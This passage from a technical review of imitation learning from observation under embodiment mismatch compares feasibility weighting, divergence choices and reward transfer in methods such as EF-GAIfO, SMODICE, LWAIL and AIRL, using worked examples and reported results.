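Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, avoid this separate stage. Their method, EF-GAIfO, trains a learner with GAIfO and judges feasibility from the transitions that the learner makes along the way. If a demonstrated transition resembles something the learner has already done, it is probably feasible. Each round of training has five steps:

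1. Run the policy and improve it with PPO, using GAIfO's reward.
2. Train a reconstruction model on the learner's new transitions. Like SAIL's planner, it is a variational autoencoder, but its output should reproduce the pair (s,s') that it was given.
3. Pass demonstrated transitions through the same model and measure the errors.
4. Convert the errors into feasibility weights.
5. Update the discriminator, using the weights for the demonstrator's transitions.

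The reconstruction model has to squeeze each pair through a short code (two numbers in one experiment and eight in another), so it learns patterns in the learner's own movements and tends to restore unfamiliar pairs badly. For states with n components, the error is

e = (1/n) Σ_d max( (s_d − ŝ_d)², (s'_d − ŝ'_d)² ),

where ŝ and ŝ' are the restored states. Taking the larger of the two errors means that a pair scores badly if either state does. The weight is

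w = (τ_high − e)/(τ_high − τ_low), cut off at 0 and 1.

For example, if τ_low = 0.1 and τ_high = 0.5, an error of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.75. EF-GAIfO sets the thresholds from percentiles of the errors on the demonstrated transitions, and gradually raises the percentile during training.

The discriminator is then trained to maximise

E_E[ w(s,s') ln D(s,s') ] + E_L[ ln(1 − D(s,s')) ].

For a perfect discriminator, the learner's reward works out as

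ln( 1 + w ρ_E(s,s')/ρ_L(s,s') ).

At a transition that both agents make equally often, the reward is 0.69 if w = 1, 0.14 if w = 0.15, and 0 if w = 0.

By this formula, the weights of truly impossible transitions should not matter, because the learner never makes those transitions and never receives their reward. In practice, however, the discriminator is a smooth network, so a high score for an impossible transition can raise the scores of similar ones that the learner can make. For example, the discriminator might reward a robot for tilting too far because the demonstrator tilted even further. Giving the demonstrator's steepest tilts less weight reduces this effect.

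### How EF-GAIfO performed

Takebayashi and colleagues first used a point that moves on a plane from (0,0) to (8,0). The state is the point's position and the action is its velocity. The learner can choose a velocity above its limit, but this ends the episode, so it fails if it copies a recording that is too fast.

The mixed-speed test used ten recordings that were slow enough for the learner and ten that were too fast, all along nearly the same path. The mixed-path test used ten recordings of each of five paths, two of which the learner could follow. Takebayashi and colleagues trained each method with 20 random seeds and ran every resulting policy for ten episodes. The second baseline, WGAIfO, also learns weights for the demonstrations, but its weighting comes from a method for recordings of uneven quality.

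| Method | Success, mixed speeds | Success, mixed paths |
|---|---|---|
| EF-GAIfO | 90% | 100% |
| WGAIfO | 20% | 20% |
| GAIfO | 15% | 50% |

The standard deviations show that nearly every policy either always succeeded or always failed. With mixed speeds, EF-GAIfO's standard deviation is 30 percentage points, the largest possible for a mean of 90%, so 18 of the 20 policies must have succeeded every time. By the same reasoning, GAIfO produced three successful policies with mixed speeds and ten with mixed paths. The 200 episodes per test are therefore closer to 20 independent results, but the difference between 18 successful policies and three with mixed speeds is still large.

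The second experiment used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a gripper, which had to walk to an object and pick it up. Takebayashi and colleagues used thirty human recordings covering three object positions, and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot might be unable to reproduce. They trained five policies per method in simulation and tested each in 100 trials per setting. They then ran ten trials per setting on a real robot.

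| Object position | EF-GAIfO, simulated | WGAIfO, simulated | GAIfO, simulated | EF-GAIfO, real | WGAIfO, real | GAIfO, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 35% | 37% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 88% | 35% | 37% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 85% | 39% | 42% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Random | 86% | 26% | 35% | 80% | 30% | 20% |

On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, and each baseline succeeded in 6. WGAIfO often tilted the robot so far that the gripper hit the ground and couldn't close, while GAIfO tended to misalign the gripper with the object. EF-GAIfO had learned to give lower weights to steep tilts.

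In all these tests, a separate, previously trained walking controller moved the legs. The new policy chose only the walking velocity, turning rate, tilt and gripper position, so EF-GAIfO did not have to estimate whether individual legs could reproduce a human's motion. Takebayashi and colleagues also didn't compare EF-GAIfO with either of the earlier feasibility scores, so we can't tell whether experience is a better guide to feasibility than a replay or a trained policy.

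### What the learner has done and what it can do

A transition can be feasible even if the learner has never made it. Early in training, this is true of most good behaviour because the learner has mostly moved badly so far. The average weights in the point experiments show the size of this effect.

| Recordings | After 100 rounds | After 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed speeds, feasible | 0.142 | 0.924 |
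| Mixed speeds, infeasible | 0.016 | 0.141 |
| Mixed paths, feasible | 0.152 | 0.721 |
| Mixed paths, infeasible | 0.004 | 0.071 |

After 100 rounds, EF-GAIfO discounted feasible transitions by about 85%. Takebayashi and colleagues reply that the accepted region grows with training, because the learner experiences more transitions as its policy improves. The weights did rise in this case. They conclude that the estimates also get better at separating feasible recordings from infeasible ones. With mixed speeds, the absolute gap between feasible and infeasible weights widened from 0.13 to 0.78, but their ratio fell from about 9 to under 7. With mixed paths, the ratio fell from about 43 to 10.

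This growth depends on the learner trying new transitions and being rewarded for repeating them. Suppose it happens to make a demonstrated transition that the demonstrator makes 100 times as often as it does. With a perfect discriminator, the reward is 4.6 if w = 1 and 2.4 if w = 0.1, so even a small weight encourages repetition. If w = 0, the reward is zero, and the learner may not repeat the transition often enough for the reconstruction model to learn it.

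The point experiments hardly test this problem, because the learner can move in any direction from any position within the speed limits. A robot that must build momentum before a jump, or keep its balance through a difficult turn, may need a long sequence of unfamiliar transitions before any of them helps. The trained-policy score is better suited to such cases, because it is computed after the learner has been rewarded directly for following the recording. However, a failure of training can still be mistaken for a physical limit.

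The moving thresholds help keep the learner from being limited by its early experience. If τ_high is the 60th percentile of the errors, then 60% of the demonstrated transitions have a positive weight, however little experience the learner has. But the same rule gives positive weight to some impossible transitions if fewer than 60% are feasible. The schedule therefore depends on a guess about how much of the recording the learner will eventually be able to reproduce.

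Xue and colleagues' method for imitating only globally accessible states has a similar weakness. In practice it can't check which states are accessible, so it uses estimates of how often policies have visited each state.

EF-GAIfO can also give too much weight to steps the robot cannot reach, because its estimate mainly reflects the robot's own motion and ignores terrain, obstacles and the placement of objects. For example, if a robot has often walked forward in the open, the method may give a high weight to a step that a wall now blocks. Takebayashi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose adding camera and depth data to the estimate.

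### When too little remains

Cao and colleagues assume that the learner can find an optimal policy by imitating the useful demonstrations. This assumption fails if every demonstration contains an impossible step that the task seems to require. If all the recordings show a jump over the bar, the replay score may give them all a weight of 0, which leaves nothing to sample. The trained-policy score gives the best of them a weight of 1, so the learner goes back to imitating a jump. EF-GAIfO can keep the run-up and the steps after landing, but the weighted recording then doesn't show how to get from one to the other.

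Discarding unreachable transitions can make a poor target worse. In the speed example, the learner can reproduce only the first six of the demonstrator's 100 transitions, all of them accelerations. If these have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, the target contains only acceleration. For a learner that repeatedly speeds up, brakes and starts again, weighting reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target from 0.58 to 0.05. For one that accelerates to 3 and stays there, it reduces the divergence only from 0.65 to 0.58. Weighting therefore turns a slight preference for the wrong behaviour into a strong one, because it removes the evidence that the demonstrator kept running fast.

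*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2025) compares weighting recordings with helping people make better ones. Four people used a hand-held copy of a robot's gripper to demonstrate inserting a pipette into a vial. An inverse model inferred the robot's action for each movement, and a forward model predicted where that action would take the gripper. The closer the prediction was to the recorded position, the higher the weight. Each person made 50 recordings with feedback, which coloured the path by feasibility after every attempt, and 50 without. The robot then learned by cloning the inferred actions, with or without the weights. The table shows its success rate over 30 attempts.

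| Participant | Neither | Weights only | Feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 87% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 27% | 67% | 90% | 93% |
| 4 | 20% | 27% | 60% | 90% |
| Average | 47% | 63% | 85% | 93% |

Weighting alone raised the average success rate by 16 percentage points, while feedback alone raised it by 38. For participant 4, weighting barely helped with the original recordings but added 30 points once feedback had improved them. This suggests that weighting works well when a recording mixes good and bad material, but much less well when most of the material is unsuitable.

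In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, a larger study with 15 participants and two tasks, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) added a handle that vibrates when a movement exceeds the robot's limits. They acknowledge that excluding infeasible data can leave too little to learn from, which is one reason they also try to improve the demonstrations. They report that their full method performed more than 3.2 times as well as learning without feedback. But feedback requires a demonstrator who can try again, so it can't improve an existing recording.

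## How the choice of distance matters when states are out of reach

Feasibility weights can shrink the unreachable part of a recording, but some of it often remains. The learner then still needs a way to tell which of its imperfect matches is closest, and this is the first question on which the views differ. If the learner can match the demonstrator perfectly, every distance is smallest at that match, so the choice of distance affects only how training gets there. Otherwise, different distances can be smallest at different behaviours. In the speed example, the closest learner under any f-divergence accelerates gently for ten seconds, while the closest under the Wasserstein distance runs at its top speed.

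### One path, several distances

On the diagonal grid, a learner that has to move horizontally or vertically at every step can do no better than a staircase of nine visits, five of them on the demonstrator's cells. The demonstrator spends 1/5 of its time in each diagonal cell, and the learner spends 1/9 in each of its nine cells. Counting all visits equally, we get the following distances between the state distributions:

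- The forward KL divergence has five equal terms, (1/5) ln((1/5)/(1/9)), which add up to ln(9/5) ≈ 0.59.
- The reverse KL divergence is infinite, because the learner enters four cells that the demonstrator never visits. The same is true of every policy this learner could follow, since any move from a diagonal cell leaves the diagonal.
- The Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½ ln(9/7) + ½ [(5/9) ln(5/7) + (4/9) ln 2] ≈ 0.19, against a maximum of 0.69.
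- The 1-Wasserstein distance is 4/9 of a cell, because 4/9 of the learner's time is off the diagonal and all of it has to move by one cell.

For comparison, the table also includes two worse paths. One stays just below the diagonal and touches it only at the two corners, and the other follows two edges of the grid. The last two rows compare one-step transitions. To compute the Wasserstein distance in these rows, we treat each transition, a pair of cells, as a point with four coordinates.

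| Distance | Staircase | Just below the diagonal | Along two edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.59 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Reverse KL | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1.35 |
| Jensen-Shannon, transitions | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1-Wasserstein, transitions | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.25 |

The f-divergences compare the two agents cell by cell, so a visit next to the diagonal counts the same as one in the far corner, and each divergence gives the second and third paths the same value. The Wasserstein distance ranks all three paths in the order most people would choose. It gives the same ranking for transitions, even though the two agents share none and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum for every path.

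### What each distance rewards

During training, the learner receives a reward in each state rather than these totals. The reward depends on how the distance would change if the learner spent slightly more time in that state. For an f-divergence, the reward is −h_f(u), where h_f is the function from f-IRL's gradient and u = ρ_E/ρ_L. For the Wasserstein distance, it is the critic's output. The next table gives the rewards for a learner on the staircase, leaving out constants and scale.

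| Distance | Reward | On the diagonal | Off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u | 1.8 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | ln u | 0.59 | −∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon | ln(1 + u) | 1.03 | 0 |
| 1-Wasserstein | g(s) | 0 | minus the distance to the nearest diagonal cell |

Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon reward the learner for reaching demonstrated cells, regardless of where it spends the rest of its time. This works on the staircase. On the path along the edges, however, the learner gets no reward between the two corners, and nothing indicates that the diagonal lies up and to the left. Forward KL is infinite on this path because the learner misses three demonstrated cells. But those cells provide no training signal until the learner happens to enter one, so the reward can be zero almost everywhere even though the loss is infinite.

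Reverse KL has the opposite fault. If the learner may also stand still, it can keep the divergence finite only by staying in the first cell forever, which gives a divergence of ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Taken literally, reverse KL therefore ranks staying there above every crossing, even one in which the learner waits ten time steps on each diagonal cell and spends only 4 of its 54 visits elsewhere.

When transitions are matched instead of states, u is zero at every step the learner can make. The forward KL and Jensen-Shannon rewards are then zero everywhere, as GAIfO's were on this grid, and the reverse KL reward is −∞ everywhere. The Wasserstein critic still has a slope because it takes into account how far apart steps are. Each of the learner's steps on the staircase is one unit from a demonstrated step, while some steps along the edges are 3.6 units away.

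### Finite recordings and smooth discriminators

Nobody trains with these exact values because, as *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, we have only a finite set of demonstrations. For a robot with continuous states, the exact calculation on such a set is useless, because two recordings of the robot walking under the same policy almost never share a state. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of points is then ln 2, and both KL divergences are infinite.

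A discriminator avoids this because its output changes gradually from one state to the next. It also makes the infinite penalties finite. If its output never falls below 0.01, the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which estimates ln u, never falls below −4.6. The estimated reverse KL divergence is then 1.72 for the staircase and 3.44 for either of the other paths. For the patient crossing it is 0.27, far below the 1.61 for standing still. With this cap, reverse KL mostly counts visits to states the demonstrator never visited, and on this grid it leads to sensible behaviour. But the size of the penalty comes from the discriminator's limits, and a longer-trained or more flexible network would bring back the preference for standing still.

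A smooth network, which gives neighbouring states similar scores, will also rate a cell next to the diagonal above one in the far corner, although the divergence treats them alike. So a practical f-divergence method also relies on a notion of closeness, which comes from the network without anyone choosing it. In Gangwani and colleagues' second study, penalising steep changes in GAIfO's discriminator made it behave more like a Wasserstein critic.

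### SMODICE and the limits of a dataset

The learners above can experiment, but when experiments are expensive or dangerous, a learner may have only a fixed dataset of its own body's past movements, including actions, and a recording of the demonstrator's states. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces SMODICE, which matches states in this setting and aims to minimise the reverse KL divergence D(ρ_L||ρ_E).

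That divergence is an average over the learner's own visits, which a learner that can't act has no means of sampling. Ma and colleagues bring in the dataset's distribution ρ_O and bound the objective in two steps. Multiplying and dividing by ρ_O(s) inside the logarithm gives

D(ρ_L(s)||ρ_E(s)) = E_L[ ln(ρ_O(s)/ρ_E(s)) ] + D(ρ_L(s)||ρ_O(s)).

Adding actions to the comparison can't make a KL divergence smaller, so

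D(ρ_L(s)||ρ_E(s)) ≤ E_L[ ln(ρ_O(s)/ρ_E(s)) ] + D(ρ_L(s,a)||ρ_O(s,a)).

Minimising the right side amounts to maximising a reward R(s) = ln(ρ_E(s)/ρ_O(s)) while staying close to the states and actions in the dataset. This reward is high in states that are more common in the recording than in the dataset. A discriminator trained to tell the recording from the dataset provides R.

The two sides of the inequality differ by the average KL divergence between the learner's choice of action and the dataset's. This gap can change which policy is best, as the two-state world shows. Suppose that "go" works half the time for the learner and that the dataset comes from an agent that chose "go" half the time. Always choosing "go" gives the lowest reverse KL divergence, 0.031, but the bound for that policy is 0.157. The bound is lowest, at 0.100, for a learner that chooses "go" only about 76% of the time.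 Its share in B is then 0.774, although it could reach 0.818 by always choosing "go". More data from the same agent wouldn't help, because the bound penalizes the learner for departing from the dataset's action frequencies.

To minimise the bound, Ma and colleagues treat the learner's shares ρ_L(s,a) as the unknowns and attach a multiplier V(s) to the flow equation of each state. The problem is convex, so they can solve its dual instead:

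min over V of (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)] + E_O[ f*( R(s) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s) ) ].

Here f* is the convex conjugate of f, f*(y) = max over x of (xy − f(x)). Both averages use only recorded data. The expression inside f* measures how much better a recorded action turned out than V predicts for that state, and its value at the optimum gives each recorded action a weight. With the χ² divergence, for which f(u) = ½(u − 1)², the weight is

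w(s,a) = max( 0, R(s) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s) + 1 ).

SMODICE then clones the dataset's actions with these weights. It trains the discriminator, V and the policy one after the other, which avoids the instability of training a policy and its critic together on fixed data. However, the learner can only copy actions in the dataset.

The derivation assumes that the dataset covers every state the demonstrator visits. This fails when the learner's dynamics put some of those states out of reach. For example, a dataset from a runner with a top speed of 3 metres per second can't include a speed of 5. Ma and colleagues remark that the assumption is for the technical development and isn't needed in practice. That is right for unreachable states, because the objective averages only over states the learner visits. But if the dataset lacks states that the learner could reach, SMODICE doesn't distinguish them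 from states that are physically unreachable.

Ma and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrator moves diagonally across a grid and the learner can move only horizontally or vertically. From 10,000 episodes of random movement, SMODICE computed a zigzag along the diagonal, which they describe as minimising the divergence between state distributions. With exact shares, however, the divergence is infinite for every path the learner can take, and R is −∞ in every cell off the diagonal. The calculation presumably used small positive numbers in place of the zeros.

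### Learning from a demonstrator with another body

Ma and colleagues then tested SMODICE with a single recording from a different body. A HalfCheetah learned from one with a torso half as long, an Ant learned from one with front legs shortened by a quarter, and an Ant in a U-shaped maze learned from a moving point. In the maze, the discriminator compared only horizontal positions. The baselines were SAIL, combined with a reinforcement learning algorithm for fixed data, and ORIL, a version of GAIL for fixed data. The table shows how much of its best score each method lost, compared with learning from a demonstrator with the learner's own body.

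| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Ant in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMODICE | 70.7% | 3.3% | 29.7% |
| SAIL | 88.9% | 6.8% | 50.6% |
| ORIL | 91.8% | 42.2% | 72.7% |

SMODICE lost the least performance in all three tasks. Its advantage can't come from the distance alone, since Ma and colleagues gave ORIL the same kind of state discriminator. They attribute the difference to the term that keeps SMODICE close to the dataset.

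The datasets also made the problem easier. For HalfCheetah and Ant, about a sixth of the transitions came from a competent agent with the learner's own body, and the rest came from random movement. On Ant, SMODICE therefore had to identify good running already in the dataset, using the states of an ant with short legs as a guide, rather than discover how a normal ant runs. On HalfCheetah, it lost 71% of its score even though the dataset contained good runs to copy, so the state ratio was a poor guide when the torso length changed.

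In SMODICE, the choice of f in the dataset term mattered for numerical reasons. Ma and colleagues used KL for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and χ² for everything else. They explain that the KL version involves the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which can be unstable. In the maze with the point demonstrator, SMODICE scored 34.3, while DEMODICE, an existing KL-based method that they modified to use a state discriminator, scored 19.8. To choose between versions without running the robot, they recommend watching the cloning loss at the start of training. If it jumps, the high weights have probably gone to the varied bad runs, which are harder to clone, instead of the few good ones.

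### The trouble with measuring distance between states

The Wasserstein distance stays finite and gives the learner a direction for improvement everywhere, but it depends on how we measure the distance between states. For a robot, even a change of units can alter which behaviour is closest to the demonstrator's.

Suppose that a demonstrator runs at 5 metres per second with its torso 1 metre above the ground. The learner can run upright at 3 metres per second, or pitch forward and reach 4 for a moment with its torso 0.2 metres above the ground. If we measure height in metres, the upright run is 2 units from the demonstrator and the fall is 1.28 units away, so falling looks like the better imitation. If we measure height in centimetres, the distances are 2 and 80. An f-divergence isn't affected, because a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor and leaves their ratio alone.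 (A discriminator network may still train differently.)

In *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) tested an existing method that scores recorded trajectories by their Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator's. They ran it on simulated robots with two ways of comparing states, Euclidean distance and the angle between state vectors. The choice between them had a large effect on performance.

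Yan and colleagues also point out that the popular dual form restricts the choice of distance, because methods enforce the critic's slope limit by penalising its gradient, which measures slope per unit of Euclidean distance. I2L's and SAIL's critics have the same form. Yan and colleagues therefore return to the primal form, which minimises over plans and allows any cost of moving probability mass from one state to another. Their method, PW-DICE, searches jointly for a plan and for learner shares that satisfy the flow equations. In a small world this is a linear program. For larger ones, they add penalties that keep the plan close to a simple reference and the learner close to a dataset, and solve a dual problem like SMODICE's.

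SMODICE is the special case in which the cost of moving mass from the learner's state s to the demonstrator's state s' is −R(s). This cost doesn't depend on s', so every plan has the same cost for a given learner, and only R matters. A Wasserstein method adds a cost that depends on both states. PW-DICE learns that part of the cost from the dataset by training an embedding in which successive states lie close together. It also doesn't need SMODICE's coverage assumption.

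### Learning the space

*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* keeps the dual form but changes the space in which the critic works. Its motivating picture shows two learner states and one demonstrated state. The learner state with coordinates closer to the demonstrated state can't reach it, but the farther one can. For instance, two points can be close together but on opposite sides of a wall.

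The method, LWAIL, first collects 10,000 transitions from random movement, without using their actions, and trains an intention-conditioned value function (ICVF) on them. This function, V(s,s_+,z), estimates the discounted number of visits to a future state s_+ by an agent that starts in s and heads for a goal z. It has the form

V(s,s_+,z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s_+),

where φ and ψ turn states into vectors and T turns the goal into a matrix. States that lead to the same futures for every goal can share the same φ, while points on opposite sides of a wall need different ones. LWAIL then freezes φ and measures the distance between states as ||φ(s) − φ(s')||.

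Imitation uses standard adversarial training on pairs of consecutive states, except that the critic takes φ(s) and φ(s') as inputs and its gradient penalty applies in the embedded space. The learner's reward is the critic's output, mapped to between 0 and 1.

A theorem partly supports the embedding φ by showing that, when transitions are nearly deterministic, an agent's transition distribution is approximately a linear function of φ(s). But the coefficients in the proof change with the pair of states, so the result is much weaker than it sounds, and the evidence for φ is mainly experimental.

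When the demonstrator and learner had the same dynamics and there was one recording, removing the embedding lowered the average score on four robots from 99 to 74, where 100 is roughly the demonstrator's level. The score barely changed on Hopper and changed slightly on HalfCheetah, but it fell from 107 to 62 on Walker2d and from 91 to 41 on Ant. In a large maze, both versions did well from the usual starting points, scoring 157 with the embedding and 148 without it. After a small random change to the starting point, the full method still scored 157, but the version without the embedding scored −11. A learner that starts away from the recorded route needs a distance that reflects which nearby states lead back to it, and straight-line distance doesn't because it ignores walls.

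According to the paper, methods that match transitions would find the best path with any distance if they had unlimited data and perfect training, and the embedding is useful because it makes learning easier. The claim about distance is true only if the learner can match the demonstrator. When it can't, the distance also determines what behavior perfect training produces, as the examples of the runner and the falling robot show.

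It is less clear that LWAIL's embedding, φ, suits unreachable states. It is trained on the learner's random movements, which never include states the learner can't reach, so φ has to extrapolate to them. Also, if distance reflects how hard it is to get from one state to another, an unreachable state is equally far from every state the learner can reach, and the distance gives no more guidance than the f-divergences do. For a runner that can't exceed 3 metres per second, the plain difference in speed works better, because 3 is closer than 1 to a demonstrated speed of 5.

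### Comparing whole runs

Another criticism of distances between state distributions is that they ignore the order in which states are visited. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Wasserstein-like distance between whole processes, which pairs the two agents' runs moment by moment and adds up the discounted distances between their states. The pairing cannot use information about either agent's future. The paper derives an exact gradient of this distance, which turns imitation into reinforcement learning with a reward implied by the pairing.

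Suppose both agents start in state 0 of the ring of three states and travel in opposite directions, with γ = 0.9 and a distance of 1 between any two states. The Wasserstein distance between the state distributions is 0.03. But the distance between the processes, scaled by 1 − γ, is 0.63, because the agents are in different states at two of every three time steps.

The demonstrator and learner may have different dynamics, and the method doesn't require knowing either agent's transition probabilities. However, it still requires choosing a distance between individual states. Comparing the two agents' states at the same moments also penalises a learner that is merely slow, as the replay and trained-policy scores did.

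### Separating the distance from the rest of the method

In one experiment, *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* compares a learned distance with an f-divergence when the demonstrator has a different body. It repeats Ma and colleagues' HalfCheetah test, with the half-length torso, and compares its result with their published scores.

| Method | Normalised score | Standard deviation |
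|---|---|---|
| LWAIL | 24.3 | 4.5 |
| SMODICE | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| ORIL | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| SAIL | 0 | 0 |

LWAIL and SMODICE are level under mismatched dynamics, although the paper concludes that LWAIL is better. Their scores differ by 1.1 points, which is well within one standard deviation. The paper also calls LWAIL robust to mismatched dynamics, which is hard to justify because its HalfCheetah score fell by about 73%, from 90 with a demonstrator of the same build to 24. SMODICE's score fell by a similar proportion.

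Even a clear win would have been weak evidence about the choice of distance, because LWAIL and SMODICE differ in other ways. LWAIL trained in the simulator for a million time steps, while SMODICE had only its fixed dataset, but that dataset contained competent runs by the learner's own body, which LWAIL never saw. LWAIL also compares pairs of states, while SMODICE compares single states. The test did not include a run of LWAIL without its embedding, which would have shown whether the learned distance helps when the bodies differ.

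Other parts of a method can matter more than the choice of distance. When the demonstrator and learner had the same dynamics, replacing LWAIL's reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3, with PPO cut its average score from 99 to 25, three times the loss from removing the embedding. GAIL with the same embedding added averaged 2.

Isolating the effect of the distance requires changing only the distance, on a target that the learner is known to be unable to reach. Ni and colleagues came close when they ran f-IRL with three f-divergences, and otherwise the same algorithm, on the simulated arm whose target lay partly beyond its reach. But different versions did well when measured by different divergences, and the experiment had no task reward to settle which behaviour was better.

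## Whether the learned reward holds under the learner's dynamics

The choice of distance affects which behaviour the learner ends up with, but an engineer may want more than one behaviour. If the robot later gets a heavier battery or loses the use of a leg, a reward that still describes the task would let it train again without a new recording. The views also differ on whether matching states can supply such a reward.

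### What training leaves behind

GAIL produces a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator is uninformative once the learner's distribution matches the demonstrator's, but it keeps some information if the learner can't match it. In the two-state world, where the learner's "go" works half the time, GAIL's reward −ln(1 − D) ends at 0.44 in A and 0.74 in B. A new policy trained on these frozen values would correctly head for B.

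In general, once the learner has matched the demonstrator's state distribution as closely as its dynamics allow, no other policy earns more from the frozen reward. If one did, moving toward it would reduce the divergence further. Other policies may earn just as much, however, and if the match is perfect, every policy earns the same.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), who introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the learned reward often explains behaviour only near the current policy, because later training updates overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. To reduce this effect, they also train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

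I2L leaves a function f(s,a). Gangwani and Peng describe it as the reward or soft advantage of the surrogate policy, π_S. With a temperature of 1, the soft advantage is

Q(s,a) − V(s) = ln π_S(a|s), where V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

Suppose we give this function to a new agent as its reward, again with an entropy bonus. Setting V = 0 in every state solves the agent's equations, since

Q(s,a) = ln π_S(a|s) + γ E[V(s')] = ln π_S(a|s), and V(s) = ln Σ_a π_S(a|s) = 0.

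When a new agent is trained with the soft advantage as its reward, its best policy is π_S whatever its dynamics are. The training therefore amounts to cloning the surrogate's actions. This is useful under P_L, where those actions suit the agent's body, but under other dynamics it is no better than ordinary cloning.

Fu and colleagues saw this effect in randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions. They learned one reward that depended on states and actions and another that depended only on states, then changed all the transition probabilities. New policies trained on the first reward did only slightly better than random ones, while those trained on the second were optimal.

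f-IRL leaves a network r_θ(s), which depends only on the state. It doesn't clone actions, but it can still be wrong about the task.

### Why paying for actions is fragile

Fu and colleagues start from a classic result of 1999 on reward shaping. Let Φ be any function of the state, called a potential. Adding

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward of each transition leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every policy. Recordings of good behaviour therefore can't tell us which potential, if any, is part of the reward.

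A learned reward can fail under the learner's dynamics when it is written in terms of actions. In an example from the AIRL paper, an agent repeatedly moves from a hub to either a good state or a bad one, then returns. Action a leads to the good state and action b to the bad one. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state. A shaped version gives 1 for choosing a at the hub, −1 for choosing b, and nothing on the way back. Both rewards produce the same behaviour as long as the actions keep their effects. If the effects are swapped for the learner, the shaped reward still leads it to choose a, which now takes it to the bad state every time.

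A reward that works under all dynamics can depend on the next state as well as the current one. Fu and colleagues conclude that it must depend only on the current state, but their proof uses a reward on states and actions, so it doesn't rule out rewards on pairs of states. If the bonus is for moving from the hub to the good state, instead of for choosing action a, it still cancels over a run after the swap.

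### The transfer theorem

Their main theorem gives conditions under which a reward on states does transfer. Ni and colleagues apply it to f-IRL. It requires that

- the demonstrator's true reward r(s) depends only on the state;
- the learned reward r'(s) also depends only on the state;
- r' and r have the same best policy under the training dynamics, with an entropy bonus;
- all states are linked under those dynamics.

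Two states are linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step. Links also chain together, so if x is linked to y and y to z, then x is linked to z. The conclusion is

r'(s) = r(s) + C

for some constant C. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the best policy when all runs have the same length, so r' is as good as the true reward under any dynamics.

The proof has four steps:

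1. If the best policies are the same, the two Q functions can differ only by a function of the state: Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − φ(s).
2. Substituting this into the equations for Q and Q' gives r'(s) = r(s) + γ E[φ(s')|s,a] − φ(s) for every action a.
3. Since r' and r don't depend on the action, the average of φ over the next state must be the same for every action. If transitions are deterministic, φ must therefore be equal at all the states that s can lead to.
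4. The links extend this equality to all states, so φ is a constant c and r' = r − (1 − γ)c.

The ring of three states shows why the links matter. If an agent can only move clockwise, each state leads to one other, so no two states are linked. The agent has no choices, so every reward fits its behaviour. If it can also stand still, state 0 leads to 0 and 1, state 1 leads to 1 and 2, and all three states are linked. How often the agent waits in each state then reveals the reward up to a constant.

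Requiring the true reward to depend only on the state can lower performance. In Fu and colleagues' tests with unchanged dynamics, AIRL scored 1,840 on HalfCheetah with a reward on states and actions, but only 892 with a reward on states alone. On Ant, the scores were 1,239 and 1,089. A reward on states can't include a penalty on torque, though this alone may not explain such a large drop on HalfCheetah.

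### When outcomes are random

Step 3 of the proof works only if transitions are deterministic, a condition missing from the theorem. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, explains that with random transitions, equal averages of φ don't imply equal values of φ. The dynamics must be rich enough that only a constant φ has the same average after every action.

Suppose an agent at a table can wait or toss a fair coin, and returns to the table after each toss. The table, heads and tails are all linked, because the agent can reach each of them from the table in one step. One reward function is zero everywhere, and another gives 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The average reward from a toss is zero under both, so the agent behaves the same way. But if a learner's coin lands heads 80% of the time, only the second reward function gives it a reason to keep tossing.

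Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found that linked states aren't enough. In their example, a middle state leads to itself and to two absorbing states with probability 1/3 each, so the three states are linked, but φ needn't be constant. (This requires the environment to choose the next state at random. If separate actions led to the three states, φ would have to be constant.)

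They propose a different condition, that P − I should have rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the best policy, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. The one-way ring meets this condition, since it has three states and its P − I has rank 2, yet every reward fits that ring. The argument for the condition sets the unknown difference between the two rewards to zero in the equation it solves, so it assumes much of what it should prove.

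The robot simulations in this literature have deterministic physics, so random transitions don't explain the results. Such transitions would matter on a slippery floor or in traffic.

### Does matching states satisfy the premise?

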